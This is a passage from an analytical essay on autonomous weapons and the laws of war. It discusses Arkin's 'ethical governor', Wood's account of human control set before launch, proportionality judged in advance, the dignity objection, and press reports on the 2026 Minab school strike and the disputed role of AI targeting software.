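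Suppose a warship in the open ocean, far from any shipping or air route, has an automatic gun with a range of 2 km. The gun fires at anything that flies towards the ship at low altitude and at more than 200 m/s. A missile travelling at 300 m/s would cross the gun's range in less than seven seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve each shot. Fishing boats and airliners don't move like this, so the gun can distinguish its targets by speed, height and heading. Rounds that miss fall into empty water, so there is rarely any civilian harm to weigh.

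Both judgements are still needed, even at sea. A yacht could be in the line of fire behind the missile. A weapon can also misidentify its target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an incoming missile. The automatic gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, locked on to the chaff, and several of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt.

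Suppose the first ship enters a port. Attackers there may use slow drones, so the crew widens the gun's profile to include slower objects. The profile then also covers a police helicopter and a hobbyist's drone, which makes distinction harder. Proportionality also arises more often, because there are flats behind the quay. If the gun fires 75 rounds a second, a three-second burst sends 225 rounds towards the shore, and most of them may miss their target. The captain might reasonably accept the risk to residents to stop a missile that could kill much of the crew. Accepting it to stop a drone that carries only a camera would probably be excessive, but the gun's radar can't detect what a drone is carrying.

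The captain of a ship in port could forbid its gun to fire towards the town. Software can enforce this limit, but the captain has then decided in advance that no threat from that direction justifies firing, even a missile that would sink the ship. The limit still rests on a judgement about proportionality, which the captain makes once to cover every attack the ship might face in that port.

### Arkin's bounded morality

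The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even without general moral competence. They would need only "bounded morality", his term for keeping to moral standards within the situations a system's designers prepared it for, such as clearing a building of snipers or guarding a perimeter.

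Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It allows the robot to fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule requires the attack. The robot therefore holds its fire in any situation that its rules don't mention, a restrictive default like the hospital shuttle's. The governor also estimates the civilian harm from each weapon and aiming point, and blocks the attack if the harm exceeds what the designers have allowed for a target of that importance. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from firing on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

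Part of the case rests on how people behave in war. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Stress can also mislead well-meaning people. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

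The governor's weakness is that it relies on labels from other software, so it can apply a rule against shooting the wounded only if that software recognises that a person is wounded. Arkin accepts that this problem remains unsolved, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet the standard. A narrow mission doesn't guarantee a simple setting either. A building that commanders believe contains only snipers may also contain a family hiding in the cellar, and the robot would then be operating outside its moral bounds without detecting it.

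### Control before launch

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that by setting limits beforehand, people can keep meaningful human control over "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or recall after launch (Wood, 2026). Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out an attack, and the "policy loop", in which people set the rules it follows. On this view, people need to be in the policy loop but may be absent from the firing loop.

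The simplest limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a large building. Users can also switch a weapon off after an hour, choose where and when to launch it, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are very unlikely to be. Either restriction lowers r in the formula for encounters, while a shorter mission lowers T. All three limits reduce the number of tractors the weapon encounters, without making it better at recognising them.

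If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the user remains responsible, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. The user must be competent enough to foresee the likely results. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what an off-the-loop weapon does. It doesn't establish that a strike is lawful, because a person can have control in Wood's sense and still make terrible decisions. In Wood's account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control over it and uses that control criminally. Wood accepts that other ethical and legal principles may still count against particular weapons. So the limits make it clear who is to blame for a bad attack, but whether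 an attack meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality still depends on how well that person chose the limits.

### When the setting changes after launch

Even well-chosen limits can go out of date. Suppose soldiers have taken over a civilian bus, and a commander sends out a weapon at 9 am to attack it. By noon, the soldiers may have returned the bus to its driver, and it may be full of passengers. A person's status can change within seconds. A soldier may surrender by putting down a rifle and raising both hands, but to a sensor, that soldier may look much like one who is preparing to fire.

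The ICRC therefore treats an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon. That person must judge every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, while allowing for foreseeable changes. The law also requires an attack to be directed at a "specific military objective", and according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets is specific enough. If it isn't, an order to destroy any tank in a certain area could be unlawful however tightly the commander limits the area.

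Wood replies that every weapon, even a bullet, leaves a gap between the decision and its effect, and that longer gaps call for more precautions. This is persuasive for a shell that lands within a minute, but less so for a weapon that waits all day for a target. Allowing only targets that are military by nature helps more, since a tank will still be military equipment hours later. But its crew may be climbing out to surrender. An operator who saw them could call off the attack if the weapon had a working data link, which the enemy has every reason to jam.

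### Can a commander weigh the harm in advance?

Proportionality is harder to settle beforehand because the advantage of destroying a target depends on the rest of the battle. Wood describes a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. Suppose there are ten, and the last is parked beside a clinic. While the battle is undecided, destroying that vehicle may be important enough to justify some risk to the patients. If the enemy is already retreating, the same strike may achieve almost nothing and would then be unlawful, even though the weapon's sensors would detect the same vehicle and clinic.

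Militaries do use numbers to help with such decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. This threshold determined who had to make the judgement, but 29 deaths could still be too many for some targets. Nobody could have listed the permitted deaths for each target in advance, because they couldn't have known how much each target would matter on the day.

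The best reply is that a commander can judge the worst case. If destroying the least valuable target the weapon might attack would justify the greatest civilian harm it could plausibly cause, every other strike it might make should also be proportionate. This condition is easy to meet in the open ocean, where the greatest plausible harm is close to zero. Beside the clinic, the commander would have to shrink the area, shorten the mission or use a weapon that a person directs. The method works only if the commander knows roughly who is in the area, and it rules out many attacks that would have been lawful. It therefore suits settings where proportionality is seldom hard to judge.

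### Do people owe their targets a human decision?

Some critics would object even if an autonomous weapon never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should belong to a human being, who can understand what it means to take a life. On this view, using a weapon that kills whoever fits a profile wrongs the victims even if the attack is lawful. Like the argument about acting for the right reasons, this objection concerns how the decision is made, so better sensors can't resolve it. The ICRC (2022) cites both ethics and law in arguing against using autonomous weapons to target people.

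The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has replied that other weapons are no more compatible with human dignity. An artillery gunner may be 20 km away and has usually not considered the soldiers killed as individuals. Wood could add that a person did decide, by choosing the profile, the area and the time. Heyns's supporters can answer that this decision was about a category, and that nobody considered the particular person who died. Arkin replies by appealing to other people's interests. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, the civilians spared would have a strong claim to their use.

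The strength of the objection depends on the target. It is weak against a gun that shoots down missiles with nobody on board, and much stronger against a drone that searches a town for men carrying rifles. A ban on targeting people would mostly track this difference, though it would still permit attacks on crewed tanks. It would also rule out some of the uses Arkin had in mind, such as hunting snipers, even if robots became better than soldiers at them.

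### The school in Minab

Limits on target and place also depend on accurate information about what is there. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reported between 150 and 175 deaths, including at least 123 children.

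Officials cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) said a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike. President Trump had blamed Iran. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

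In those reports, the United States had identified the site as military years earlier, and its use had since changed. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), which cites American media.

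The role of AI is disputed. CCTV reports that some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence platform, and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence for "expediency", including alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Both accounts could be true if they concern different people or different software.

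These reports describe an error in the information behind the target, not a weapon that chose the school for itself. A missile can hit exactly the permitted place and still kill children if the record of that place is wrong. The shuttle's geofence has the same weakness when roadworks appear overnight. Wood argues that software that recommends targets can weaken human control more than an autonomous weapon does, because people may defer to it while formally making every decision. The reports of over-reliance on Maven would fit that concern if the investigation confirms them.

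A large share of a target list can become outdated even if places change slowly. Suppose 1% of the military sites on a list turn to civilian use each year. After seven years without a check, about 68 of every 1,000 would be civilian, compared with at most about ten if the list were checked every year.

A military could therefore limit the age of its information by having software block strikes on any target that nobody has checked in the past six months. A block is harder to ignore than a warning, because someone has to check the target again or take responsibility for overriding the block. The software would still allow a strike on a school that opened last month if the site was last checked three months ago, and an analyst in a hurry could renew a target's date after glancing at an old photograph.
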